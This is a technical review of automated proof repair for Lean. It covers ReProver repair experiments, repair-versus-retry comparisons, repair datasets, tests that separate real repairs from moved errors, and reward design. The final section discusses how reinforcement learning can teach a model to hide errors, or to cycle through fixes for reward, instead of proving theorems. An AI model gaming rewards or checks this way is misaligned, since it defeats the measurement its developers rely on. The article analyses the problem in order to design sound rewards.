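Deng and colleagues added a repair step to ReProver, which builds a proof one tactic at a time. ReProver keeps a queue of proof states, takes the most promising one, proposes several tactics for it and runs each in Lean. If Lean accepts a tactic, the resulting proof state joins the queue. ReProver normally discards a rejected tactic, but in the modified version a repair model rewrites it and Lean runs the new tactic from the same proof state. The search ends when it finds a proof or after 600 seconds.

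The researchers ran both versions on 1,990 theorems from LeanDojo, a benchmark drawn from Mathlib. With eight candidate tactics per state and no repair, the prover solved 34.8% of the theorems. Allowing one repair per rejected tactic raised this to 38.7%. The prover solved 83 theorems it had missed without repair, but lost 6 it had solved because the repairs used up time it needed. Allowing two more repairs per tactic added only three theorems to the net gain.

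In the run with one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 of ReProver's tactics. The repair model turned 5,543 of them, or 6.2%, into steps that Lean accepted:

| Error | Share repaired | Repaired | Rejected tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress, including `simp` failures | 14.6% | 1,476 | 10,110 |
| `apply` or `exact` did not fit the goal | 13.2% | 212 | 1,600 |
| `rfl` did not close the goal | 11.0% | 976 | 8,847 |
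| Unknown name | 5.4% | 386 | 7,164 |
| Rewriting step failed | 4.7% | 760 | 16,141 |
| Missing instance | 2.0% | 95 | 4,712 |
| Syntax error | 2.0% | 76 | 3,731 |
| Type mismatch | 1.8% | 328 | 17,839 |
| Unsolved goals or timeout | 0.8% | 20 | 2,391 |
| Other | 7.1% | 1,214 | 17,099 |

Deng and colleagues use "shallow" to describe the failures in the first three rows, which a small edit to the tactic can fix, but not the repairs. If `simp` makes no progress and the model replaces it with a lemma that closes the goal, the repair advances the proof even though the failure was shallow in their sense.

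The paper also concludes that the benefit of repair comes almost entirely from shallow failures. The table supports a weaker claim, since its first three rows contain 2,664 of the repaired tactics, or 48%. The table also counts steps, and the paper does not break down the 83 gained theorems by type of error.

Type mismatches were the most common error and among the hardest to repair. Deng and colleagues suggest that fixing them requires a different proof strategy. This fits the earlier theorem about n − 5 = k, where a missing inequality caused the mismatch. But a single annotation fixes some mismatches completely, so the low repair rate may be partly due to the repair model, which has only 4 billion parameters.

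### Why the totals don't give a conversion rate

The 83 are theorems and the 5,543 are tactics, so dividing one by the other (1.5%) does not give the share of cleared errors that led to a proof. On average, Lean rejected 45 tactics per theorem and accepted almost three repaired ones.

Suppose the prover works on three theorems. On the first, the model repairs three tactics, but the final proof uses none of them and the prover would have found it without them. On the second, the proof needs two repaired tactics. On the third, one repaired tactic supplies the hardest step, but time runs out before the prover finishes the rest. The model has repaired six tactics, and the prover has proved one theorem it would otherwise have missed. At least three of the six repairs made mathematical progress, including the one on the theorem that stayed unproved.

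An accepted step is also weaker evidence than a finished proof because a valid step can leave a goal that is impossible to prove. In the running example, `positivity` fails on the goal 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1. A repair model could replace it with `apply add_nonneg`, the lemma that a sum of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. Lean accepts this and leaves two goals, 0 ≤ x² − 2x and 0 ≤ 1. The first is false at x = 1, so the proof can't be finished from there, yet the step would count as a successful repair in the table. ReProver can return to the earlier state and try another step, but a model that edits a single draft may keep the bad step and use its remaining attempts on the impossible goal.

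Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason for editing whole proofs. They cite a step-by-step prover for the seL4 operating system kernel. The prover succeeded on about 77% of theorems on average, but on only about 20% of the 393 whose known proofs were longer than ten lines. Bad steps have more chances to accumulate in long proofs, although long proofs are also harder for other reasons.

Even so, repaired steps lead to complete proofs. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment on competition problems from another benchmark, Lean Workbook, using a version of the prover that could not look up relevant lemmas. Allowing one repair per tactic raised the number of solved problems from 21 to 39 out of 98 in one set and from 17 to 27 out of 89 in the other. The prover still solved every problem it had solved without repairs.

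### Repair compared with fresh attempts

Repair takes time that a prover could spend on new candidates. In the LeanDojo experiment, allowing one repair per tactic raised the average time per theorem from 200.5 to 367.3 seconds and the share of theorems solved by 3.9 percentage points. Increasing the number of candidates from five to eight, without repair, added less to the average time (84.5 seconds) and more to the share of theorems solved (4.9 points).

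Deng and colleagues warn that theorems that time out distort these averages, so they prefer to give both versions the same time limit on each theorem. With eight candidates, repair was then ahead by 0.6 points at 100 seconds and 2.8 points at 600 seconds. But they never tried more than eight candidates, and twelve or sixteen might have done better than repair in the same 600 seconds.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared repair with fresh attempts at whole proofs. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialized prover. They gave Qwen 167 hard problems from miniF2F and DeepSeek-Prover 137 of the same problems. For each problem, they took one failed proof and its error message, then varied how much of that material they showed the model. A problem counted as solved if at least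 one of four new proofs passed. Their checker attached each proof to the original theorem and rejected placeholders, so a model couldn't succeed by weakening the statement.

Every prompt below includes the instruction to produce a correct, complete proof. All but the first also mention that an earlier attempt failed.

| What the model sees | Qwen (167) | DeepSeek-Prover (137) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 45 | 34 |
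| Notice of the failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The usual repair prompt contains the failed proof and its error message. DeepSeek-Prover solved 12 problems with this prompt and 34 when simply told to try again. Qwen solved 40 and 45, a difference that could be chance. Individual proofs passed about equally often under the two prompts (106 and 110 of 668), but the passes with the repair prompt covered fewer problems.

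Thirty of the problems in both sets could not be solved under any prompt because the current version of Mathlib no longer parses the notation in their statements. Leaving them out makes the differences about a fifth larger and changes none of the conclusions.

Most of the harm came from showing the models their failed proofs. When Qwen saw its failed proof without the error message, 16.6% of its new proofs were identical to the failed one except for comments and spacing. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figure was 60.8%. None of these copies passed. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of another theorem, the models copied their own earlier proof in only 0.6% and 1.6% of cases, and the number of solved problems recovered, so the extra text alone was not the problem. Li and Li note that copying accompanied the lower success rate but may not have caused it.

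For Qwen, adding the correct error message to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. Another problem's message, of similar type and length, raised it only to 27, so the content of the message mattered. But most of this gain came from proofs in the obsolete syntax of Lean 3. Fifty of Qwen's failed proofs used that syntax, usually opening with the keyword `begin`, which Lean 4 doesn't recognize:

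| What Qwen sees | Solved, Lean 3 failed proof (50) | Solved, other failed proofs (117) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31 | 14 |
| Notice of the failure | 21 | 12 |
| Notice and failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 25 | 15 |
| Notice, failed proof and another problem's error message | 15 | 12 |

When Qwen was given a Lean 3 proof without its error message, it tended to write Lean 3 again, and 73.5% of its new proofs contained `begin`. The message reports `begin` as an unknown identifier, which points the model back to current syntax. As with the missing bracket in the first section, the message concerns the text, and the mathematics comes afterwards. On the other 117 problems, the total was 15 with the message and 10 without it, a difference that could be chance.

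The error message didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. Its failed proofs were in Lean 4, but 18 of them failed on unknown identifiers, and in all 18 the identifier was a name that Mathlib has since changed, such as `add_right_neg`, which is now `add_neg_cancel`. A model trained on the old library may not produce the new name, and the error message doesn't include it.

Li and Li also let the models continue for up to 64 attempts, with ten runs on each of 11 problems per model. Each prompt showed as many of the latest failures as would fit. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when the prompt included failed proofs and error messages, compared with an estimated 62.8% for 64 independent attempts, based on 640 fresh proofs per problem. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs, compared with an estimated 75.3% for independent attempts. The gap for Qwen is uncertain with so few problems, but the gap for DeepSeek-Prover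 is too large to be due to chance.

When the prompt included both Qwen's earlier proofs and the error messages, 65.7% of its attempts exactly repeated one of those proofs. When the prompt included only the error messages, Qwen never repeated a proof exactly, and it succeeded in 63.6% of runs, about as often as with fresh attempts.

These comparisons measure effort in attempts, which favors repair because its prompts are longer. A repair prompt for Qwen averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 tokens per run, counting prompts and answers, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points for Qwen and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover. When counting only the tokens the model writes, Qwen's repairs did about as well as fresh attempts at 20,000 tokens.

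The two studies are compatible because they used repair differently. In Deng and colleagues' system, the prover proposes its usual candidates and repair adds more, so a bad repair only wastes time. The repair model was trained for the task, and it sees one rejected tactic instead of a whole failed proof that it could copy. Li and Li replaced fresh attempts with repairs, using models that had no extra training in repair. They advise leaving the failed proof out of the next prompt.

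Stronger systems may do better. Li and Li mention a contrary result by Requena and colleagues (2026), whose agent proved theorems more cheaply by refining its attempts than by starting over each time. That agent used frontier models, searched the library and managed what stayed in the prompt. Any of these could explain the difference, but Li and Li tested none of them.

### Trained repair and artificial faults

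Wang and colleagues trained the repair model used in the ReProver experiment on APRIL, their dataset of altered proofs. Swapped theorems account for 59.5% of the failing proofs in APRIL, swapped tactics for 24%, and lines rewritten by a language model for the remaining 17%.

The researchers gave each model one attempt at 1,835 failed proofs, made from 200 theorems that were not in the training data. The percentages of successful repairs were:

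| Model | All | Tactic swapped | Theorem swapped | One line rewritten | Several lines rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on APRIL | 27.4 | 39.7 | 26.8 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B, trained on APRIL | 31.9 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
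| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, trained on APRIL | 34.6 | 41.7 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26.8 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 32.6 |

These models also learned to explain each error in words. Training Qwen3-4B on repair alone raised its overall rate further, to 31.2%.

Training greatly improved repair of swapped tactics and theorems. On lines rewritten by a language model, the two specialized 8-billion-parameter provers hardly improved, and the larger Goedel prover, which was not trained on APRIL, did better than any model that was. The difference may arise because a model can learn to reverse a swap by recognizing which name looks out of place. The rewritten lines are probably closer to the mistakes that provers make. They are also a small part of the training data, which may be enough to explain the weaker results.

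The version of Qwen3-4B trained on repair alone repaired 31.2% of APRIL's failures but 6.2% of the tactics rejected in ReProver's search, even though APRIL required the whole proof to compile and the search required only an accepted step. Every failed proof in APRIL has a correct version that shares much of its text, while a rejected tactic may come from a proof state with no easy way forward, or even from a false goal. The comparison is rough because the model was trained on whole proofs but had to repair isolated tactics in the search.

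The history of the dataset suggests that artificial failures contain too many local faults, which a small edit can fix. Wang and colleagues first tried to use natural failures by giving one prover's failed proofs to another for repair. The second prover usually wrote a new proof from scratch, so they couldn't pair the result with the original mistake, and they abandoned the method. That decision probably excluded many failures that needed a different argument. It may also have excluded some easy ones, since a prover used to writing whole proofs may start over unnecessarily.

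Of Khrulev's damaged proof plans, DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 79 to 81 of the 91 with a single local defect, but only 13 to 18 of the 39 that lacked a proof, depending on the interface. The same model's overall score on a benchmark could therefore range from about 40% to almost 90%, depending on the mix of these two kinds of fault.

Natural failures include many superficial faults too. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system that translates descriptions of programs into formal specifications in Lean, recorded the causes of 3,852 repair rounds. Misuse of Mathlib's definitions and theorems accounted for 29.7%, missing instances for 23.8%, type mismatches for 12.6% and parse errors for 11.3%. Only 10.0% involved proof obligations. Repair raised the share of hard problems with an accepted specification from 22.1% to 95.7%. Writing a specification requires much less proving than a competition problem, so a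 prover would probably make a different mix of errors. Still, artificial failures can under-represent the most superficial faults as well as missing arguments. APRIL leaves out parse errors by design, and obsolete syntax was a major cause of failure in Li and Li's experiment.

*ProofRepairBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 127 difficult repair problems in Lean, tests language models with several strategies for generating repairs. Its premise is that provers now tend to write a whole proof at once, which rarely passes at first but may be easy to repair. A score on such a benchmark better predicts a prover's performance when the faulty proofs closely resemble that prover's own.

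### The missing rate of shallow repairs

None of these figures measures how often repairs are shallow. To measure that, researchers would have to collect edits that cleared the reported error and find the share that left the theorem no closer to a proof. Deng and colleagues counted 5,543 cleared errors but did not judge what each repair contributed. Li and Li counted complete proofs. An attempt that failed their check may have cleared the original error and moved the gap elsewhere, or made real progress and ended one step short of a proof. Wang and colleagues' success rates have the same limitation.

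No study appears to have published how often clearing an error leads to a finished proof. The nearest measurements come from ordinary programming. *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026) tracked compiler errors as language models converted user-interface code to run on Huawei's operating system. The share of errors that persisted through a repair round rose from 80% to 91% over successive rounds. In 73% to 85% of files, the number of errors increased in at least one round. By the fifth round, about half of the repairs returned the code unchanged. Doubling the limit to ten rounds produced almost no further successes.

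*MemoCoder* (2025) tested a system that writes and repairs short programs. When a program failed to compile or failed its tests, the next attempt had the same type of failure more than 70% of the time.

Researchers still could not identify shallow repairs by making the same measurement for proofs, because edit B can change the error message in the same way as a real repair that unmasks an unrelated error. Logs from a search like Deng and colleagues' would be a better starting point. Each accepted repair in them links one proof state to the next, so researchers could estimate the probability of finishing the proof before and after the repair.

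## Tests that tell a real repair from a moved error

A single repair can be judged from the proof before the edit and the proof after it. The following six checks run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Lock the theorem, so that its statement means the same in both versions.
2. List the obligations in each version.
3. Confirm that the new obligations together suffice for the theorem.
4. Try to refute each new obligation.
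5. Test whether cheap automation can turn a new obligation back into an old one.
6. Compare the completion probability of the two versions.

The early checks settle many cases, so a system rarely has to pay for the last one.

### Checking the statements

Locking the theorem's text is not enough, because a repair can still change the definitions the theorem uses. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes Axiom Math's tools for Lean, gives the example of a file that defines its own `sqrt`, a function that returns its input unchanged, and then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The file compiles, but the tool `verify_proof` compares the elaborated statements and rejects it. The tool also rejects every `sorry`, so for an unfinished proof only the comparison of statements is useful. It assumes that every fact in the file went through Lean's kernel, and the paper includes a file that adds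 a proof of a false statement with the kernel check switched off, which slower checkers catch.

Axiom Math's tool for turning gaps into lemmas can list the obligations, each stated for arbitrary values of its variables. In the running example, the failed `key` line becomes the lemma that 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 for every real x. Edit C's helper is the same lemma with t in place of x, so a comparison that ignores variable names will match the two.

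Such a list can be incomplete. Xin and colleagues warn that the extraction fails on some inputs. *Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which presents a search system for Lean, describes how a tactic can also defer an obligation, so that the search counts the theorem as solved although a gap remains. The system replays each finished proof from the start to rule this out.

The third check replaces each new obligation with an unproved lemma and compiles the rest. If the rest fails, the goal at the failure is also an obligation and belongs on the list. In an example from *AXLE*, a model tried to prove that the greatest common divisor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 divides 2(m − n), where m − n is an integer subtraction. Its draft failed, and the tools turned two intermediate claims into separate lemmas, one stating that the divisor divides (2m + 1) − (2n + 1) and the other that this difference equals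 2(m − n). Both lemmas use natural-number subtraction, which gives 0 whenever m < n, so in that case they are true but don't help prove the theorem. The main proof handles m < n separately, and compiling it confirms that no obligation is missing.

Model-written lemmas often fail these checks. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model split goals about programs into lemmas and required a proof of the goal that uses every lemma. Depending on the benchmark, Lean rejected that proof in 44.9% to 59.4% of attempts. Random testing also refuted at least one lemma in 31.8% to 46.4% of runs. Random testing works well here because the lemmas concern numbers and lists that a program can generate.

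### Checking for a reworded obligation

The fifth check uses a few fixed tactics to try to derive the old obligation from the new one, and the new one from the old. If both attempts succeed, the new obligation is probably the old one reworded.

The first attempt must not use the edit's own proof, because that proof may contain the missing idea. The helper 0 ≤ t² yields `key` when t = x − 1. A simple tactic given only the helper won't find this value, so the test correctly treats the helper as something new.

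*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) uses a similar test, called BEq+, to compare translations of the same theorem. One of its tactics, `exact?`, searches Mathlib for a fact that closes the goal. The search may find a proof that never uses the other statement, so BEq+ checks that the proof does use it. In proof repair, though, a proof that ignores the old obligation is a good sign. `positivity` proves 0 ≤ t² by itself, so that obligation is easy, whatever its relation to `key`.

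Here are the expected results for the four edits and the helper about t². The last column comes from reasoning about a typical prover, not from measurement, and p is that prover's chance of finishing from the original draft.

| Version | What still needs a proof | Refuted? | Old obligation reworded? | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 | No | | p |
| Edit A | Nothing | | | 1 |
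| Edit B | The theorem, given 0 ≤ x² | No | Yes | About p |
| Edit C | 0 ≤ t² − 2t + 1 for all t | No | Yes | About p |
| Edit D | 0 ≤ t² − 2t for all t | Yes, at t = 1 | No | 0 if the helper stays |
| Helper about t² | 0 ≤ t² for all t | No | No | Near 1 |

In edit B, subtracting 1 from both sides of the theorem gives the old obligation, and the extra hypothesis 0 ≤ x² is always available.

None of these edits needs the sixth check. A harder case is the sketch from LEAP in which the helper k ≤ K contains nearly all the remaining work. That helper is true and isn't a rewording of the theorem, so the only way to tell how much progress the sketch made is to try to finish the proof.

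### Why logical equivalence cannot measure progress

The fifth check depends on weak tactics. With a strong prover, it would classify almost everything as a rewording, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two unrelated facts, that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Mathlib contains proofs of both. To show that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second outright, and the same works in reverse.

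Researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 104 pairs of statements that differ in meaning and asked it to prove that each statement in a pair implied the other. With the two most permissive of four prompts, its proofs compiled in both directions for 43 pairs under one prompt and 45 under the other.

In the proof of a true theorem, every true obligation is logically equivalent to every other, and to no obligation at all. An untouched draft and a nearly finished one can therefore differ only in how much work it takes to find the rest of the proof, which depends on the prover. The earlier theorem about n − 5 = k, for example, is much easier with `omega` than with `linarith`. A claim that a repair made the proof easier to finish therefore has to specify a prover and a budget.

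SemantEq replaces logical equivalence with a stricter relation. Two statements pass only if each can be turned into the other through a chain of permitted steps: logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations or equivalences from the library, substituting for a variable, and dropping or adding parts in ways that only weaken a statement. After finding a proof, its search program tries it again without the starting statement and discards the result if the proof still works. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to test such safeguards, SemantEq accepted none, while BEq+ accepted 54. But SemantEq missed about a third of the equivalent pairs in its main test, so a repair system that used it would fail to recognize some valid rewordings.

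Even a perfect test of meaning would not measure progress. By SemantEq's definition, 0 ≤ t² and the original `key` are equivalent, because substituting t = x − 1 and expanding turns the first into the second, and substituting x = t + 1 turns the second into the first. But the failed proof lacked this substitution. SemantEq's search program doesn't generate values to substitute, so it would probably miss the equivalence, which is an advantage when judging repairs.

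The length of a statement is a cheap substitute for its difficulty. Li and colleagues use it in Goedel-Code-Prover, where d(G) is the number of logical and arithmetic operators in a goal G. If the lemmas suffice and survive random testing, the split scores

max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0),

where d̄ is close to the operator count of the longest lemma. Otherwise it scores 0. In their example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, which gives roughly 0.5.

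Counted by hand, `key` in the running example has six operators, including "for all". Edit C's helper also has six and scores 0. The helper 0 ≤ t² has three and scores 0.5. Edit D's helper would score above 0 because it is shorter than `key`, but it is refuted, so it scores 0. These scores rank the three helpers correctly, but the restatement 2x ≤ x² + 1 has five operators and scores 0.17, although it gets the proof no further.

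On the benchmark Verina, an unnormalized version of this score ranked a randomly chosen proved problem as simpler than an unproved one about 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the score can rank two edits of the same proof, because it compares different problems, and short problems tend to be easy however a model splits them.

### Comparing completion rates

The direct test is to run a fixed prover many times from each version and compare how often it completes the proof. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define the progress of a reasoning step as the change it makes in a prover's success rate. They worked with ordinary written solutions to mathematics problems and checked the final answers, but the definition carries over to Lean.

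Their results show that the prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from both versions and a very weak one from neither, so the difference is near zero either way. Suppose an edit raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 5% to 15%. With four attempts, the completion probability rises from 19% to 48%. With 128 attempts, it rises from 99.9% to almost exactly 100%, so the edit looks worthless. When Setlur and colleagues used progress estimates to guide a small model's search, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. A sensible prover for testing a repair is one that sometimes finishes the original draft but often fails.

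The estimates are also noisy. Suppose a prover finishes the original in 8 of 32 attempts and the edited version in 12 of 32. The success rates are 25% and 37.5%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with n attempts at each version, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The standard error here is 11.5 points, so the difference is about 1.1 standard errors. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear more than a quarter of the time. With 256 attempts at each version and the same rates, the standard error falls to 4.1 points and the difference is about 3.1 standard errors. A gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one of every 500 comparisons.

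About 108 attempts per version are needed to separate these rates by two standard errors, and roughly four times as many if the gain is half as large. Even with that many attempts, a system that tests 100 useless edits and accepts every gain of at least two standard errors as real will accept two or three of them.

The test is least informative for hard theorems. If the prover fails in all 32 attempts from each version, the test shows almost nothing, because 0 out of 32 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 9%. Running the prover on each obligation separately can help, because it can reveal that an edit made one obligation provable while another still blocks the theorem.

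### Whether the prover may undo the edit

How harmful edit D looks depends on whether a prover starting from it may delete the false helper. If it may, it can go back to the original draft and look for the square, and its completion probability will be close to p, reduced only by the time lost. If it has to keep the helper, the probability is zero.

The stricter rule is better for judging an edit, since it measures what the edit contributed rather than how well the prover recovers from it. But a helper should count as kept only if it is proved. Otherwise, if the helper is a separate lemma, the prover could leave it unproved at the top of the file and finish the theorem by proving `key` another way.

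The rule used to predict whether a whole system will succeed should match what that system can do. A model that revises a single draft may or may not delete a bad helper, so its real completion probability lies between the two figures.

Kim and Yun use an extreme version of the strict rule in an idealized account of their rewards. Once a proof contains an error, they set its chance of success to zero for good. This makes sense for a proof that a model writes once, from top to bottom, but the rule can't compare repairs, because the original draft and edit B both contain an error and would both get zero.

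*VERITAS* (2026), a search system for Lean, keeps the verified steps above the first error as a new starting point, so a repaired proof that fails further down is treated as having a longer verified beginning. Edit B therefore counts as an improvement on the original, whose first step fails. This does little damage, because the theorem remains the goal and the search has only gained a useless hypothesis. A separate critic also gives each starting point a value between 0 and 1, which could correct the mistake if the value reflects that 0 ≤ x² doesn't help.

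### Predicting the remaining steps

Hundreds of attempts per edit take a lot of compute, whereas a trained model can estimate the remaining work in one pass. To build such a model for *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran ReProver on theorems from Mathlib and Lean Workbook Plus, took the shortest proof it found for each theorem, and labelled every proof state with the number of tactics left. The average proof had only 2.5 steps, so they discarded most of the short ones, which raised the average to 10.1. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the label from the proof state and the tactics so far.

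The model predicted the exact number of steps for 75.8% of the test states, with an average error of 3.15 steps. Since exact predictions add nothing to that average, the wrong ones must have been off by about 13 steps on average. Without the earlier tactics, accuracy fell to 62.5% and the average error rose to 5.08 steps. Errors this large are a serious problem for judging repairs, because an edit may shorten a proof by only one or two steps, and comparing the proof before and after the edit takes two predictions.

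The predictions did improve search when combined with ReProver's usual ranking, which orders proof states by the probabilities that its language model assigns to the tactics leading to them. When George and colleagues gave the predicted number of steps a weight of 0.2 in this ranking, the share of Mathlib test theorems proved rose from 41.4% to 45.2%. When they ranked by the predictions alone, the share fell to 18.5%.

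A larger limitation for repair is that the model was trained only on successful proofs. It will predict a number of remaining steps even for a false goal, which no number of steps can prove. Two of the paper's examples show a similar problem. Lean could not interpret parts of either theorem and had filled them with `sorryAx`, so neither goal was the intended one, but the model still predicted one remaining step for the first and ten for the second. The evaluation did not include failed proofs, so the model's behavior on them has not been measured. A repair system would have to run the refutation check first and treat predictions for unfamiliar kinds of goals with caution.

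Recent provers include similar estimates. Reap's model predicts how many tactics a proof still needs, and it too learned only from successful proofs. When a goal splits into parts, Reap uses the estimate for the hardest open part. If one part needs seven tactics and another needs two, finishing the shorter one leaves the estimate at seven. *NanoProof* (2026) trains its critic to predict the depth of the remaining proof, which also stays the same when a shorter part is finished. Such an estimate can guide a search well, but a repair test based on it would show no progress when an edit discharges one of the shorter obligations.

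As Wang and colleagues trained their prover, its proofs took fewer steps and each step accomplished more. A step count from one prover may therefore mean little for another.

### IneqAgent's progress score

*IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves inequalities in Lean by searching through partial proofs and extending each one with new lemmas that Lean has already verified. A complete proof scores 1 and a rejected extension scores 0. A valid extension that leaves goals open gets the average of two scores, one computed by simple rules from Lean's result and the text of the proof, the other given by a language model.

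Suppose a partial proof has two placeholders. One edit closes the first and adds no new `have` lines. Another adds four trivial `have` lines, each with a proof, and closes neither. The Lean-based half treats them as follows:

| Rule | Close one placeholder | Add four trivial lines |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, with placeholders allowed | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Text has changed | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.18 for each placeholder removed | +0.18 | 0 |
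| −0.04 for each placeholder left | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| 0.05 for each new structured line, up to 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Compiles and has changed, without new structured lines | +0.03 | 0 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.57 |

One edit removes half of the remaining placeholders and the other removes none, but their scores differ by only 0.05. An edit that changes only a comment would score 0.40. An edit that closes a placeholder and also adds the four trivial lines scores 0.79, so padding raises the score even when the repair is real.

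These rules can't detect a false helper either. If the original `key` had a placeholder, edit C would score 0.51 and edit D 0.56, because D adds one more `have` line. IneqAgent avoids this problem because it requires proofs of new lemmas, but a system that works from sketches could not reuse the formula.

The other half is meant to supply what the rules lack. A language model receives the theorem, the proof before and after the extension, and Lean's result, and scores the progress from 0 to 1. Under the prompt, it should credit resolved obligations and useful intermediate results, and give nothing for longer text, cosmetic edits or unsupported claims. A small credible step should get 0.25 and a substantial one 0.5. If the model gives 0.5 for closing the placeholder and 0 for the trivial lines, the combined scores are 0.56 and about 0.29, a much wider gap.

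That depends on the model recognizing triviality, which is easy for `1 + 1 = 2` but hard for a plausible inequality. In the running example, 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1.01 is true and looks almost the same as `key`, but it gives only x² − 2x + 2 ≥ 0.99, which is weaker than the theorem. A judge that reads the text could easily call it a useful intermediate result, whereas compiling the last line would expose the gap.

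The judge can also undervalue a good step that may look trivial, such as the one-line fact 0 ≤ (x − 1)². The prompt's instruction to give low scores when the evidence is unclear makes this mistake more likely. The judge also compares each proof only with the one before it, so it can't detect when the search has returned to an earlier version.

IneqAgent counts consecutive attempts without useful progress and lowers the priority of proofs that stall. But any changed extension that compiles and leaves goals open resets the count, even if it adds only trivial lines.

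Lean checks the final proof, so a bad score can waste time but can't make IneqAgent accept a false result. The full system solved 175 of 186 problems. It solved 170 without the tree search, but removing the search also removed the score, so the comparison does not show how much the judge contributed or how often it was right.

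## How to reward a fix in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a proof or a repair, a program gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If hiding an error gets the same reward as proving something, the model will tend to learn whichever is easier, which is usually hiding the error.

### Four rules applied to the same edits

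The table applies four possible reward rules to edits A to D from the running example. The last column depends on assumed completion probabilities of 0.40 for the original draft and 1, 0.15, 0.40 and 0 after edits A, B, C and D.

| Edit | Reported error disappears | Fewer errors | Finished proof | Change in completion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplies the square | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.60 |
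| B: weakens `key` | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C: adds an unproved copy of `key` | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: adds a false helper | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.40 |

The value of 0.15 for edit B assumes that the prover wastes much of its budget trying to use 0 ≤ x². If the prover ignored this useless claim, it would do about as well as before, and edit B would score about 0.

If the reward depends only on whether the reported error disappears, all four edits earn the same reward. Counting errors lowers the score of edit B but not of C or D, whose gaps produce only warnings. Counting each placeholder as an error would reduce the scores of C and D to 0, but it would do the same to the useful edit that adds the helper 0 ≤ t² with a placeholder. Error counts can also rise after a real repair, as in the earlier theorem with three inequalities.

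Rewarding only finished proofs gives sensible results for all four edits. It also gives 0 to the edit with the helper 0 ≤ t², the same reward as the false helper in D gets. If the t² helper raises the completion probability to 0.95, the rule in the last column gives it +0.55.

### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress can backfire. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for progress toward a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not penalized for riding away.

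*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards avoid this problem. It describes a task as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and may earn a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In proof repair, a state is the current draft and the number of rounds left, an action is an edit, and a finished proof earns 1.

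A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state. When an edit leads from state s to state s′, the model receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For an attempt that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + ...

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next one, and every later potential except the last cancels in the same way. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every attempt that starts from the same draft, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

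Let Φ be the completion probability and γ = 1. Edit A earns 1 for the finished proof and a bonus of 0 − 0.40, which gives the +0.60 in the table. If the model makes edit B (−0.25), restores the original (+0.25) and then makes edit A (+0.60), the total is still 0.60. Repeatedly breaking and fixing the proof therefore adds no reward.

A rule that rewards every cleared error also rewards such a cycle. In the earlier cycle between a type mismatch and a failed `linarith`, each move of the cast receives a reward of 1, so ten moves receive 10 without any progress, while finishing the proof at once receives 1. Rewarding increases in completion probability but ignoring decreases causes the same problem, because every return from edit B to the original receives 0.25.

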